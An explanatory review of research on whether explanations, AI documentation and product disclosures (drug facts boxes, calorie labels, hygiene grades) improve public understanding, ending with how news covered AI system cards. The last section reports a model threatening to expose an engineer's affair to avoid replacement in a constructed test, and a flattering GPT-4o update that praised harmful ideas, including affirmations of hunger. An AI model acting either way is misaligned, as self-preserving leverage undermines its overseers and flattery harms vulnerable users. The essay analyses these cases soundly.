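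Chen and colleagues measured only immediate effects. Viewers may have forgotten the explanation by the next day, while people who hear similar messages repeatedly may change their beliefs more than these participants did.

### Explaining a writing assistant

In the cover-letter experiment by Rismani and colleagues, explaining how the system works also did not improve oversight. People who learned how the writing assistant worked left more errors in their letters than people who learned only how to use it. The first group watched a nine-minute video, and the second group watched a four-minute one. Everyone then had up to 20 minutes to write, with the researchers present. The assistant offered up to five suggestions at a time, and the researchers had set it to put an error in two of every five.

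All the participants noticed that some suggestions contained errors, so even those who accepted flawed ones knew the assistant could be wrong. Some said they avoided flawed suggestions, and others said they accepted them and corrected the errors afterwards. The researchers suggest that people who knew how the system worked may have paid more attention to a suggestion's content than to its grammar.

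Language background is another possible explanation. English was the first language of 42% of the group that learned how the assistant worked, compared with 67% of the other group. That difference could be due to chance, but people writing in a second language may make more mistakes of their own, and the error count covered the whole letter. Rismani and colleagues found no clear sign that first language affected how many flawed suggestions people accepted, but they did not report the same check for errors in the finished letters.

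The two groups asked for suggestions about equally often and edited them about as much. Their letters were similar in relevance, flow and tone. Both groups watched a video, so the results can't show how either would have compared with people who received no introduction.

### Training a small language model

People may learn more from building a model than from hearing about one. Nicolas Pope and Matti Tedre developed the Little Language Machine, a program that trains a small language model in a web browser. A student trains the model on a chosen text, such as children's stories or Shakespeare's works. The model produces random characters at first, then increasingly coherent text within minutes. The student can change the text, model size or training time and see how the output differs.

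In *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (Pope and Tedre, 2026), first-year students at a Finnish university used the program for homework in an introductory computing course that had not yet covered machine learning. Before and after the homework, they explained in writing why language models sometimes produce false or strange text. Pope and Tedre sorted the explanations of 162 students into categories and compared each student's two answers.

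Mentions of misconceptions fell from 37 to 10. Some students had thought, for example, that the model was searching the web badly or mistranslating English into Finnish. The share of students who blamed the training data rose from 13% to 38%. The researchers' significance test treated the two sets of answers as coming from different people, but the change is large enough to remain significant in a test for paired answers.

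The study had no control group, so some of the change may have come from other causes. Students had a week to think or read about the question, and may have written more carefully the second time. These causes seem unlikely to explain all of the change, because the new answers closely matched what students had just seen on their screens. The study also had no delayed test, so it doesn't show whether students remembered the explanation a month later.

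It is less clear whether the new explanations help people use a chatbot. Students often wrote that a model had too little data or too little training, and that does explain why a small model produces nonsense. But a commercial chatbot has had far more of both and still makes mistakes, usually fluent ones, so a student who concludes that more data solves the problem might trust a large model too much. The misconception about web searches is also partly true now, because many chatbots can search the web.

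Students on a computing course may also be more interested in how models work than most users. The study gives good evidence that a hands-on exercise can change how such students explain a model's errors, but the students were not asked to predict an error or decide whether to trust an answer.

### How people generalise from a few answers

To make those decisions, users have to judge how well a model will do on questions they haven't asked yet. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) was an early study of this problem. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 kinds of task, including school subjects, law and logic.

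For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, a computer program could predict the changes from the text of the questions. Vafa and colleagues compare this with judging a person's expertise. If someone can solve a college physics problem, we expect them to be able to do elementary mathematics, but we learn nothing about their knowledge of Japanese literature.

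Language models don't always fit this pattern. In the paper's hypothetical example, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but fails at simpler single-variable calculus. Users who try the first model learn to give it only arithmetic, but those who see the second solve an advanced problem may assume it can do all mathematics.

Suppose the user has 40 arithmetic questions, 30 on single-variable calculus and 30 on multivariable calculus. The value of using a model is then:

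value = right answers − (cost of a mistake × wrong answers)

The first model answers 40 questions, all correctly, so its value is 40. The second answers all 100 and gets 30 wrong, so its value is 70 minus 30 times the harm of a mistake. If a mistake does more harm than a right answer does good, the user is better off with the weaker model, even though the stronger one can answer every question the weaker one can.

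Vafa and colleagues found a similar reversal when they applied their program's predictions of people's beliefs to real models. Larger models did better when mistakes did little harm, but the most capable models, such as GPT-4, could do worse when mistakes did serious harm, because people became overconfident after seeing a few good answers. This result comes from a simulation in which nobody actually chose which questions to give the models. The models are also several years old, so the result can't show how badly people misjudge current ones. The reasoning still applies to any model whose strengths and weaknesses differ from a person's.

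An explanatory post that reports only a model's success on very hard problems could encourage the same mistake. To predict which easier questions the model will get wrong, readers need to know where it tends to fail, and knowing that it predicts the next word isn't enough.

### Teaching people where models fail

Researchers have tried teaching users about these failures directly. They look for groups of questions that a model often gets wrong, describe what the questions have in common, and show users the descriptions. Earlier attempts had disappointing results, and *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) investigated why.

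The researchers first checked whether a language model's errors followed patterns that people could be taught. In two sets of questions, they found sizeable groups on which the model made many errors. Teaching people such patterns helped them anticipate when the model was likely to fail, but it did not make people and the model more accurate as a team.

These two results are compatible. A user who rightly distrusts an answer still needs a way to find a better one, and most participants in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues had no way to do so. Stringham and colleagues conclude that success will also depend on better automatic methods for finding the patterns.

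*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports a school trial in which French pupils aged 13 to 15 attended a two-hour workshop on how language models generate text, why they make mistakes, and why a fluent answer is not necessarily a good one. In small groups, the pupils then judged chatbot answers and rewrote requests that had produced poor answers.

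Two days later, these pupils and a control group who had not attended the workshop each solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. For each problem, the researchers suggested a question to ask the chatbot. Half of the suggested questions left out important information, but the pupils did not know this. The final sample had 76 pupils from the workshop and 40 from the control group.

| Outcome | Workshop | Control |
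|---|---|---|
| Used a suggested question that lacked information | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Used a suggested question that was complete | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up after using an incomplete question | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average score for the final answers, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

When the suggested question was incomplete, pupils from the workshop asked follow-up questions about twice as often as other pupils, which was the clearest difference between the groups. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answer was correct. Their final scores were about one point higher, a modest but statistically significant gain.

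The workshop may have made pupils more critical of suggested questions in general, as well as better at spotting incomplete ones. They used fewer complete and incomplete suggestions than control pupils, though the difference for complete ones could be due to chance. The groups did not differ significantly on a combined measure of how well pupils told the two kinds apart. But the extra caution did not appear to hurt the workshop pupils. Their answers did not get worse when they replaced a complete question with their own, whereas control pupils' answers did.

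The school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, so the groups may already have differed, for example in science ability. Workshop pupils also spent part of the two hours practising with a chatbot, and the control group had no comparable activity, so the trial can't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of practice. The two-day delay is short, but it rules out a change in behaviour that lasted only for the rest of the lesson.

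Questionnaires would have missed most of this. Pupils' answers about how much they trusted AI and how useful they found it barely changed after the workshop, and did not predict how they used the chatbot or how well they did. A company that surveyed readers' attitudes after publishing a post could similarly miss a change in their behaviour, or report a change in attitude that did not affect how they used its model.

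Other teaching has been less successful. In a 2025 school study by Puppart and Aru, cited by Clerc and colleagues, a short AI literacy lesson did not reduce over-reliance on ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations. The two trials measured different skills. Pupils can often spot an incomplete answer by comparing it with the problem in front of them, but they may need knowledge they don't have to recognise a false fact. Clerc and colleagues did not teach pupils to check facts against outside sources, so their results don't show whether a workshop could help pupils recognise false facts.

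### An experiment that included a company post

No published experiment appears to have tested whether reading an AI company's explanatory post makes people's beliefs about a model more accurate. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) included such a post, but tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's opinions of it.

The participants were 815 US adults without a background in computing. Each read a packet of seven or eight pages, excerpted from three published texts. Some read about language models, in a packet that included *Introducing OpenAI o1-preview*, OpenAI's 2024 announcement of a model designed to reason at length before answering. Others read about systems that recommend films and products. The researchers edited each packet into two versions, one of which described AI in more human terms. For example,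 that version referred to how models "think", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

Participants answered questions before and after reading about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of AI, whether it will replace workers, how well safety tests work and whether AI is good for society. To analyse the answers, the researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the results:

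Bayes factor = probability of the results if there is an effect ÷ probability of the results if there is none

A value well above 1 is evidence for an effect, and a value well below 1 is evidence for no effect. When the researchers combined the data for the two technologies, there was evidence of no difference between the human and neutral wording on 12 of the 13 outcomes, and the result for the other was inconclusive.

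The OpenAI post may still have had an effect. Both groups who received the language-model packet read a version of it, so comparing them can only show the effect of the wording. Measuring the effect of the post itself would require a similar group who had not read it. The questions covered opinions about AI in general and didn't ask people to predict what o1-preview would get right or wrong.

A fifth group of 97 people read about severe risks from AI and afterwards viewed AI's effect on society less favourably (Bayes factor about 147,000) and had less confidence in safety tests (Bayes factor 37). The result for safety tests is less certain than its Bayes factor suggests, because the researchers asked different questions about them before and after the reading, always in the same order. The change in views of AI's effect on society is more convincing evidence that a single reading session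 can shift opinions, but it doesn't show that the new opinions were more accurate.

Hou and colleagues also tested people's understanding with three questions after each text. In one question about the OpenAI post, people chose whose level the model was said to match on difficult tests, with options from high-school students to professional engineers. A reader could answer correctly by remembering the company's claim, without learning anything about when the model makes mistakes.

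Even so, about one in six people who were paid to read a few pages about language models, written for a general audience, failed a short quiz on them. The researchers excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of the nine questions right, which left 337 of the 400 people who read about language models and 381 of the 400 who read about recommendation systems. The texts or questions about language models may have been harder.

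### How much time and attention the teaching took

All of these studies made sure that people spent time with the material:

| Study | Time | Reason to pay attention | Comparison group | Test after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Under 5 minutes of video | Pay, and no way to skip ahead | No video (random) | Immediately |
| Rismani and colleagues | 4 or 9 minutes of video | Researchers present | Shorter video (random) | Immediately |
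| Hou and colleagues | 38 minutes on average, with surveys | $16.50 and a quiz on each text | Same texts, different wording (random) | Immediately |
| Pope and Tedre | Homework within a one-week sequence | Part of a compulsory course | None | After the homework |
| Clerc and colleagues | 2 hours | School lesson | No workshop (not random) | 2 days |

A published post has none of these advantages. In the NameDrop experiment, students spent only enough time on the terms of service to read about 200 words, half the length of Ranney and Clark's explanation of global warming. Someone who chooses to open a company's post will probably spend longer on it, but can still leave after the first paragraph, whereas Chen's participants could not leave a video early.

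People who choose to read such posts are also likely to differ from the participants in these studies. Chen and colleagues deliberately recruited people who knew little about AI, while a post about a new model probably attracts people who already follow the subject and have fewer basic misconceptions to correct. The experiments may therefore overstate how much a typical reader learns from a post. School lessons are more likely to reach people with little interest in AI, because pupils have to attend.

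## Evidence from food, medicine and privacy disclosure

Food makers, drug companies, lenders and restaurants have had to publish facts about their products for decades. Weil, Graham and Fung (2013), in *Targeting Transparency*, trace such requirements in the United States back to at least 1906, when Congress passed a food and drug law. Researchers can therefore study labels that millions of people see while shopping, as well as texts given to volunteers in experiments.

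Shoppers may learn from a label and choose better, or the manufacturer may improve the product because the label would otherwise expose a weakness. Public understanding improves only in the first case, but a better product also helps people who never look at the label.

### The drug facts box

Printed advertisements for prescription drugs in the United States come with a "brief summary" of information about the drug. In a 2009 paper quoted by HCPLive, a news site for doctors, Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch wrote that neither the law nor the drug regulator's guidance dealt with routinely publishing figures on how well a drug works. They had designed a one-page table, called the drug facts box, to fill this gap.

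The box covers one drug and one use, and compares people who took the drug with people who didn't. WNIN (2014), a public broadcaster, describes the box for the sleeping pill Lunesta. People with insomnia fell asleep in 30 minutes with Lunesta and 45 minutes with a sugar pill, and they slept 37 minutes longer with Lunesta. Woloshin and Schwartz said some people might think these benefits are worth taking a drug for and others might not, so readers are left to decide for themselves.

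The three researchers tested the box in two randomized trials with adults aged 35 to 70. The Doctor Will See You Now, a health website, reports that 231 people compared two heartburn drugs and 219 compared two drugs for heart disease. In each trial, one group saw advertisements with the usual brief summaries and the other saw them with facts boxes. According to KFF Health News' *Study Researches Ways of Getting Drug Information to Consumers*, the boxes listed the rate of each side effect, the benefit over a placebo and older treatments, the year of approval, and alternative treatments.

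Among people who saw the boxes, 68% chose the objectively better heartburn drug, while most people in the control group chose the other one. Few experiments with AI cards gave participants a choice with a right answer.

The trials don't show how much of the improvement came from the table itself. *Risk communication in tables versus text* notes that most studies of fact boxes lacked a control group that received the same information in another format. The box gave readers figures on benefits that the brief summary didn't have to contain, and a plain paragraph with the same figures might have worked almost as well. The evidence was also limited for a long time. *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People's Comprehension* describes a guideline on health information for which only two small trials of fact boxes were eligible. Both had positive results, but the guideline made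 no clear recommendation.

### Absolute numbers and a single comparison

The same drug can look much more or less effective depending on how its results are expressed:

absolute reduction = risk without the drug − risk with the drug

relative reduction = absolute reduction ÷ risk without the drug

Suppose one drug lowers the risk of a heart attack from 2 in 100 to 1 in 100, and another lowers it from 40 in 100 to 20 in 100. An advertiser could truthfully claim that either drug halves the risk. But the first drug prevents one heart attack for every 100 people who take it, and the second prevents 20. Readers who see the absolute numbers can tell the drugs apart without knowing what a relative reduction is.

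The comparison column matters because many people get better, or feel ill, without the drug. Lunesta users fell asleep in 30 minutes, for example, but people given a sugar pill took only 15 minutes longer. The column can also show that a drug has no clear benefit. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, which Woloshin co-wrote, reproduces a box for the drug aducanumab. The box shows that the drug's two main trials, taken together, found no meaningful difference from a placebo in memory, reasoning or functioning. Beside this result, it lists serious harms such as bleeding in the brain.

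AI companies' claims can mislead in the same way. If a model makes "40% fewer factual errors" than its predecessor, errors may have fallen from 50 in 100 answers to 30, or from 5 to 3. A user should still check most answers from a model that makes 30 errors, but might reasonably stop checking unimportant answers from one that makes 3.

### Calorie labels

Many people understand calorie counts, and menus show them while people are choosing what to eat. Clarke, Pechey and colleagues (2025), in *Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol*, reviewed 25 studies of such labels for Cochrane, an organization that summarizes medical evidence. Sixteen of the studies took place in real restaurants, cafeterias or supermarkets.

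In 16 randomized studies with 9,850 people, labels reduced the calories that people selected by 0.06 standard deviations. The reviewers assumed that an average meal has 600 kilocalories, with a standard deviation of 185:

reduction = 0.06 × 185 ≈ 11 kilocalories

Calorie labelling reduces the calories people select by 1.8%, or about two almonds per meal, according to Cochrane's *Calorie labelling leads to modest reductions in selection and consumption*. The reviewers rate the certainty of this estimate as high. The reduction in what people ate was larger, at 35 kilocalories or 5.9%, but the reviewers rate that estimate as low certainty, and it comes from eight smaller studies.

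An average reduction of 11 kilocalories could come from a few diners making large changes. If one diner in 20 chose a meal with 220 fewer kilocalories and the rest ignored the label, the average would be the same, but the label would be very useful to those few diners. The review also doesn't show how much people learned, because the studies measured what people chose and ate, not whether their estimates of calories became more accurate. Someone could learn from a label that a salad has more calories than a burger and still order the salad.

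Labels that rate a product or warn about it can have larger effects. *Impact of color-coded and warning nutrition labelling schemes* combined studies published up to May 2021. Traffic-light colours multiplied the odds of choosing a healthier product by 1.5, and warnings about nutrients such as sugar or salt multiplied them by 3.6. If 20% of shoppers would choose the healthier product without a label, traffic-light colours would raise that share to about 27%, and warnings would raise it to about 47%.

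The law professor Ryan Bubb distinguishes disclosure that instructs people from disclosure that aims only to influence them. In *TMI?*, he says the second kind works on intuition and is meant to move beliefs or behaviour in a chosen direction. A warning on a food packet can influence shoppers without instructing them, since they can obey it without knowing how much sugar the packet contains. A similar warning might steer people away from asking a chatbot about drug doses. But to judge whether the warning had improved their understanding, researchers would still have to ask them how often the chatbot gets doses wrong.

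### Labels that change the product

*A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors and Industry Practices* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2019) examines the effects of food labels on shoppers and manufacturers separately. It combines 60 studies from 11 countries on several kinds of label, including nutrition panels, menu calorie counts and claims such as "low-sodium".

| Who responded | What changed | Average change | Number of study results |
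|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers | Calories | −6.6% | 31 |
| Consumers | Total fat | −10.6% | 13 |
| Consumers | Vegetables | +13.5% | 5 |
| Manufacturers | Sodium in products | −8.9% | 4 |
| Manufacturers | Artificial trans fat in products | −64.3% | 3 |

The fall in calories is more than three times the Cochrane estimate for calories selected, but close to its less certain estimate for calories eaten. Shangguan and colleagues also accepted weaker evidence. Many of their studies weren't randomized, and some relied on self-reported diets, whereas Clarke and colleagues required objective measurements.

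The largest change was in the recipes. When a manufacturer removes trans fat from a biscuit, everyone who eats the biscuit benefits, including people who have never read a nutrition panel. But the estimate comes from only three results, and the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 37.5% to 91.1%. Bad publicity about trans fat may also have contributed to the change.

The researchers found no significant change in products' calories, saturated fat, sugar or fibre, though few studies had looked at these. In Tufts Now's *Front and center* (2018), Dariush Mozaffarian, the study's senior author, noted that sodium and trans fat are both additives. Companies may find additives easier to change than ingredients the food naturally contains.

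Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014), in *Disclosure*, conclude from a wider review that disclosure often has little effect on the people who receive it but significantly changes the behaviour of those who have to provide it. They call this the "telltale heart effect". Weil and colleagues cite research on chemical companies that cut their toxic pollution after learning they would have to report it, before the public or the press had responded.

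Writing a disclosure can also change how an organisation works. *The Hidden Work of Securities Disclosures* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) draws on interviews with professionals at mutual funds, which pool the savings of 128 million Americans. It argues that the duty to draft, publish and update accurate documents brings in lawyers and sets up routines that protect investors who never read the documents. The interviewees have a reason to describe their own procedures favourably, so the interviews are better evidence of how the effect could work than of how large it is.

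Disclosure can make providers behave worse too. Weil and colleagues warn that hospitals required to publish some measures of patient safety may neglect the others, or discourage high-risk patients whose deaths would hurt their figures. An AI company that published its error rate on one test could similarly train its model to do well on that test and do less to reduce mistakes the test doesn't measure.

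### App privacy labels

Privacy labels are the most similar of these to AI documents, because they describe software that users can't easily inspect. Apple and Google ask developers to state what data an app collects and why, and show the answers on the app's download page.

The privacy label is in a good place for people choosing an app, but they may still not notice it. We can learn little about this from usability studies, because researchers direct people's attention to the label, but we can learn whether people understand it once they have seen it. *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* (2023) found that both Android and iPhone users had difficulty understanding the information. A short format is therefore not enough if readers don't know the categories. For instance, "Data linked to you" doesn't tell a user who will see their location.

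The labels can also be inaccurate, because developers fill them in themselves. *Longitudinal Analysis of Privacy Labels in the Apple App Store* (2022) cites several studies of this problem, including one on the difficulties developers have in creating accurate labels and one that measured non-compliance with Apple's labels on a large scale. Even an honest developer can get a label wrong, because many apps include code from other companies and the developer may not know everything that this code collects.

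A reader who fully understands an inaccurate label will end up with a false belief. Loewenstein and colleagues distinguish claims that outsiders can verify, such as the calories in a burger, from claims they can't, and argue that requiring people to disclose unverifiable facts is useless because nobody can tell whether they are true. AI documents contain both kinds. Anyone with access to a chatbot can test how often it gets historical dates wrong, but users can't check a company's description of its training data or of how its staff use a model.

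### The dispute over mandated disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think that most mandatory disclosure policies fail and can't be repaired. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), they searched the statutes of three US states and found several hundred disclosure requirements, from payday loan terms to dog breeders' contracts. They then reviewed research on whether the requirements worked and concluded that they generally did not.

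They argue that success depends on too many people doing difficult things. Lawmakers have to identify the right facts and describe them clearly in a law. Companies have to interpret the law, collect the data and present it well. Customers then have to read the result, understand it and work out what it means for their decision, even though many of them would rather not make the decision.

Better writing solves only part of this problem. *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), an essay by Ben-Shahar and Schneider in The Regulatory Review, describes how a US agency redesigned the forms that explain mortgages. The new forms did well in laboratory experiments. But an improved form is only one of at least 50 that borrowers receive when they complete a house purchase, and together these can easily exceed 100 pages. They call this the accumulation problem. Each new disclosure takes some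 attention away from the others, and no single agency can reduce the pile.

Their criticism is narrower than it may sound. They accept that people need information and can use it, and *Response to Disclosurites* excludes from the criticism reports that a government collects to enforce its own rules. Their argument therefore applies less to the documentation that the EU AI Act requires than to California's public transparency reports, though users don't receive those reports before they start chatting.

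In the best-known defence of disclosure, *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies*, Weil, Fung and colleagues (2006) argue that a disclosure policy works only if the information becomes "embedded" in the everyday decisions of both the people who use it and the organisations that provide it. For example, people see a letter grade in a restaurant window while deciding where to eat, and the owner sees the effect on sales and has a reason to clean the kitchen.

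In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil examined 18 disclosure policies and found that the published information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant. Their 2013 article describes disclosure as a demanding cycle in which customers have to understand the information and act on it, and companies have to notice the change and respond usefully. They add that governments should look for other methods when there is no agreed measure or when a risk is impossible to explain clearly.

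Both sides agree that disclosure must meet many conditions to work and often doesn't. They disagree about how often it works and what to do when it fails. Ben-Shahar and Schneider would repeal useless disclosure requirements and make lawmakers consider more direct rules. Weil and colleagues would redesign disclosures and keep updating them. Bubb rejects any general presumption for or against disclosure and recommends testing which disclosures work.

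Calorie labels show how hard it is to settle the argument with evidence. Ben-Shahar and Schneider say that people order slightly less from a labelled menu but then eat more between meals. The Cochrane review confirms the small drop in what people order. But many restaurant studies followed people for only one meal, so they can't show whether people eat more later.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider also pay too little attention to how disclosure can change products. They judge disclosure by whether it helps people make better decisions, but if it leads a company to remove trans fat from a biscuit, the people who eat the biscuit benefit even if they never thought about trans fat. The law professor Eric Orts similarly argues in *Defending Disclosure* that having to report something can lead a company to review its own conduct.

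### Restaurant hygiene grades

For years, both sides of the dispute treated restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles as the model of successful disclosure. Fung, Graham and Weil presented the grades as an ideal case. Ben-Shahar and Schneider once called them an "emblem of simplification" but later doubted the results.

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station used hidden cameras to show dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later, Los Angeles County voted to give every restaurant a grade card, and inspectors began issuing them in January 1998. The county had inspected restaurants before, but restaurants hadn't displayed the results in their windows for customers to see.

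Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), reported three effects:

- Inspection scores rose by about 5%.
- Restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than restaurants with a B, whereas revenue had not depended on hygiene scores before the cards.
- Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%.

The fall in hospital admissions was important because the higher scores could also have meant that inspectors had become more lenient once a bad grade could drive away customers. If fewer people were getting ill, the kitchens had probably become cleaner. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grades after the study, and officials or commentators cited the drop in illness in 61% of the adoption debates that Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) identified in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*.

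Ho and colleagues had believed the finding and were planning a trial of restaurant grades in Seattle. When they calculated how large the trial needed to be, they found that hospital admissions varied too much from year to year for even a 20% drop to show. They then went back to the Los Angeles data to see why the effect had been so clear there.

Jin and Leslie had compared the change in Los Angeles with the change elsewhere:

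effect of grades = change in Los Angeles − change in the comparison area

Their comparison area was the rest of California, and their data started in 1995. Ho and colleagues extended the data back to 1983 and found that, before the grades began, Southern California had suffered the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history. Admissions in Los Angeles peaked in 1994 and were already falling when restaurants posted the first cards. Northern California had no comparable peak, so its admissions had less room to fall.

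The rest of Southern California is a better comparison because it had the outbreak but no new grades. Foodborne admissions fell by roughly 17% both there and in Los Angeles, so the estimated effect of the grades is about zero. When the researchers applied the original method to the Southern California counties that hadn't introduced grades, they found nearly the same "effect" as in Los Angeles.

Ho and colleagues also found a fault in the statistical model. It assumed that outside Los Angeles, foodborne illness and other digestive disorders followed the same trend, although one was falling and the other rising. With the rest of Southern California as the comparison, the original model estimated a drop of about 24%. Correcting the fault changed the estimate to a rise of 2%, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

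In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion that admissions fell relative to the rest of California. They confirmed that the difference from the rest of Southern California was not significant, and suggested that the grades might also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. Ho and colleagues had tested for such spillovers and found none. Spillovers also can't explain a decline that began years before the grades. Ho and colleagues' reanalysis is more convincing than the reply, and the claim that grades kept people out of hospital lacks good support.

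Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the results for inspection scores and revenue. The revenue result is still evidence that customers responded to the grades. The higher scores are harder to interpret without the health result, because they could reflect cleaner kitchens, more lenient inspectors or both. *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho's study of more than 700,000 inspections, found evidence of grade inflation in San Diego and of inconsistent scoring in New York. The Transparency Policy Project, which Fung, Graham and Weil direct, cites both findings.

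A later experiment with the review website Yelp supports the idea that timing matters. According to *Digitizing Disclosure*, showing San Francisco's hygiene scores on Yelp reduced people's intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%. Restaurants with an alert were also less likely to get a second one. The city had already inspected and scored these restaurants, so the difference came from where and how people saw the results.

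### What carries over to AI

A company could show a chatbot's users something like a drug facts box when they ask a type of question that it often gets wrong. The figures in this example are invented:

| Out of 100 questions about local history | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answering from memory | 55 | 35 | 10 |
| Chatbot with web search | 80 | 15 | 5 |

A user doesn't need to understand language models to see that turning on web search would avoid 20 wrong answers in 100. The table uses absolute numbers, makes one comparison, and concerns a choice the user can make immediately. In the market experiment by Erlei and colleagues, short facts shown when people were choosing also improved their decisions.

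AI models change more often than drugs do. A drug's active ingredient stays the same while it is on sale, so a box based on good trials can remain useful for years. A table about Anthropic's Fable 5.1, for example, would have needed replacing about two months later, when version 5.2 came out. Weil and colleagues warn that out-of-date disclosures can mislead people and create new risks. A company would therefore have to repeat the tests and update the table with every release.

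AI developers also lack a shared measure like the kilocalorie, which means the same on every menu. They choose their own tests and may count a refusal to answer as a failure, as neutral or as a sign of honesty. Until they agree on a method, users can't compare one company's table with another's. An outside body could set the questions and do the scoring, as county inspectors do for restaurants, though grade inflation suggests that someone would have to check the scorers too.

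The hardest problem is probably that chatbots have so many uses. A drug facts box covers one use of one drug, and a restaurant grade covers only hygiene. People ask the same chatbot about tax, poetry and chest pain, so they would learn little from one overall score, while a separate table for every subject would be too much to read, like the pile of mortgage forms. A reasonable compromise would be to cover a few subjects where mistakes are common and serious, chosen through interviews with users, as in the mental models approach.

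Publishing such figures could also lead companies to improve their models, much as labels led food makers to change their recipes. Companies would probably make the easiest changes first. For example, a company can reduce a model's wrong answers by making it decline more questions, so a table should report refusals as well.

Users would benefit from a more accurate model even if they never saw the table, but they would not necessarily understand the model better. Someone who had judged the old model's accuracy correctly and didn't hear about the improvement would trust the new model too little.

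## How the documents reach the public through the news

People can also learn about a system card without opening it, when a reporter or specialist reads it and writes about it. News coverage solves much of the problem of exposure because it reaches people who would never have looked for the original. But it also shortens the text drastically, and headline writers have to leave out most of the conditions.

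Lay users most need to know whether a behaviour appeared in a test the company constructed or in ordinary use. A reader who confuses the two will misjudge how their own chatbot will behave.

### The blackmail test

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it published a 120-page system card. Three paragraphs of the card describe a test of what Anthropic called "opportunistic blackmail". Testers asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company. They gave it emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. They also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

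The model often threatened to reveal the affair, and did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said its replacement shared its values and was more capable. Anthropic added that the model much preferred ethical means, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, so the testers had built a scenario in which it could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. The company also wrote that such behaviour was hard to produce and did not seem to affect the model in more ordinary circumstances.

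Fortune's headline for Nolan (2025), *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair*, could describe a real scandal, and Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) doesn't mention a test in its headline either. People who opened the articles could learn more. Fortune's summary called the test fictional, and Axios mentioned fictional emails. The difference between headline and story is clearest in the BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed*:

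| Detail in the system card | BBC headline | BBC story |
|---|---|---|
| The model faced replacement | Yes | Yes |
| The company was fictional | No | Yes |
| Emails revealed an affair | No | Yes |
| Testers told the model to think about its goals | No | Yes |
| It could only blackmail or accept replacement | No | Yes |
| It preferred ethical means when it had them | No | Yes |
| It chose blackmail in 84% of runs in one version | No | No, only "often" |

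The BBC's readers could therefore tell that this was a constructed test, provided that they read past the headline. The missing 84% may even have helped them, because the number is easy to misread. It applies only inside the scenario:

chance of blackmail in a conversation = chance that the situation arises × chance of blackmail in that situation

The card doesn't estimate how often such a situation arises, but if it arose in one conversation in ten million, an 84% rate would mean fewer than one attempt per ten million conversations. The behaviour can therefore be rare overall, as Anthropic said, and still occur in most runs of one test.

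The blackmail target in the card was a fictional engineer, but some later accounts changed the target to a user. Rogelberg (2026), in *'Maybe me too'*, another Fortune article, reported on Anthropic's research into the causes of the behaviour. The headline and opening sentence both described Claude as blackmailing "users", although the opening sentence also mentioned an experiment. O'Reilly's *Whistle-Blowing Models* likewise described threats against "a user", but noted that the behaviour was not known to have occurred outside research. The change is small, but it gives anyone who uses a chatbot a reason to think it might blackmail them.

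News coverage can also become outdated. A later post on Anthropic's alignment blog mentions substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, so someone who remembers only the 2025 headlines may have the wrong idea about current models.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In the blackmail case, the company told the public about something that no user had seen. But when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, users had already seen the problem. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, and users soon complained that ChatGPT was praising almost anything they wrote. The problem was already news when OpenAI published its explanation on 29 April.

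OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* is short and fairly plain. It describes the withdrawn update as "overly flattering or agreeable", attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, and lists planned fixes. It doesn't give an example of a flattering answer or estimate how often users received one.

News accounts supplied the examples of sycophancy. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported that ChatGPT had supported delusions and destructive ideas. In *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, DeepLearning.AI, an education company, repeated a case from Bloomberg. A user testing the same version of ChatGPT that everyone else was using pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, which ChatGPT wrote.

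Readers of these accounts had little reason to think the behaviour had appeared only in laboratory tests. DeepLearning.AI's headline attributed the withdrawal to users' reports, and VentureBeat's was about ChatGPT itself. This coverage was more useful to lay users than the company's text, because an example of a chatbot praising a dangerous idea makes the behaviour easier to recognise in one's own chats than the word "sycophancy" does.

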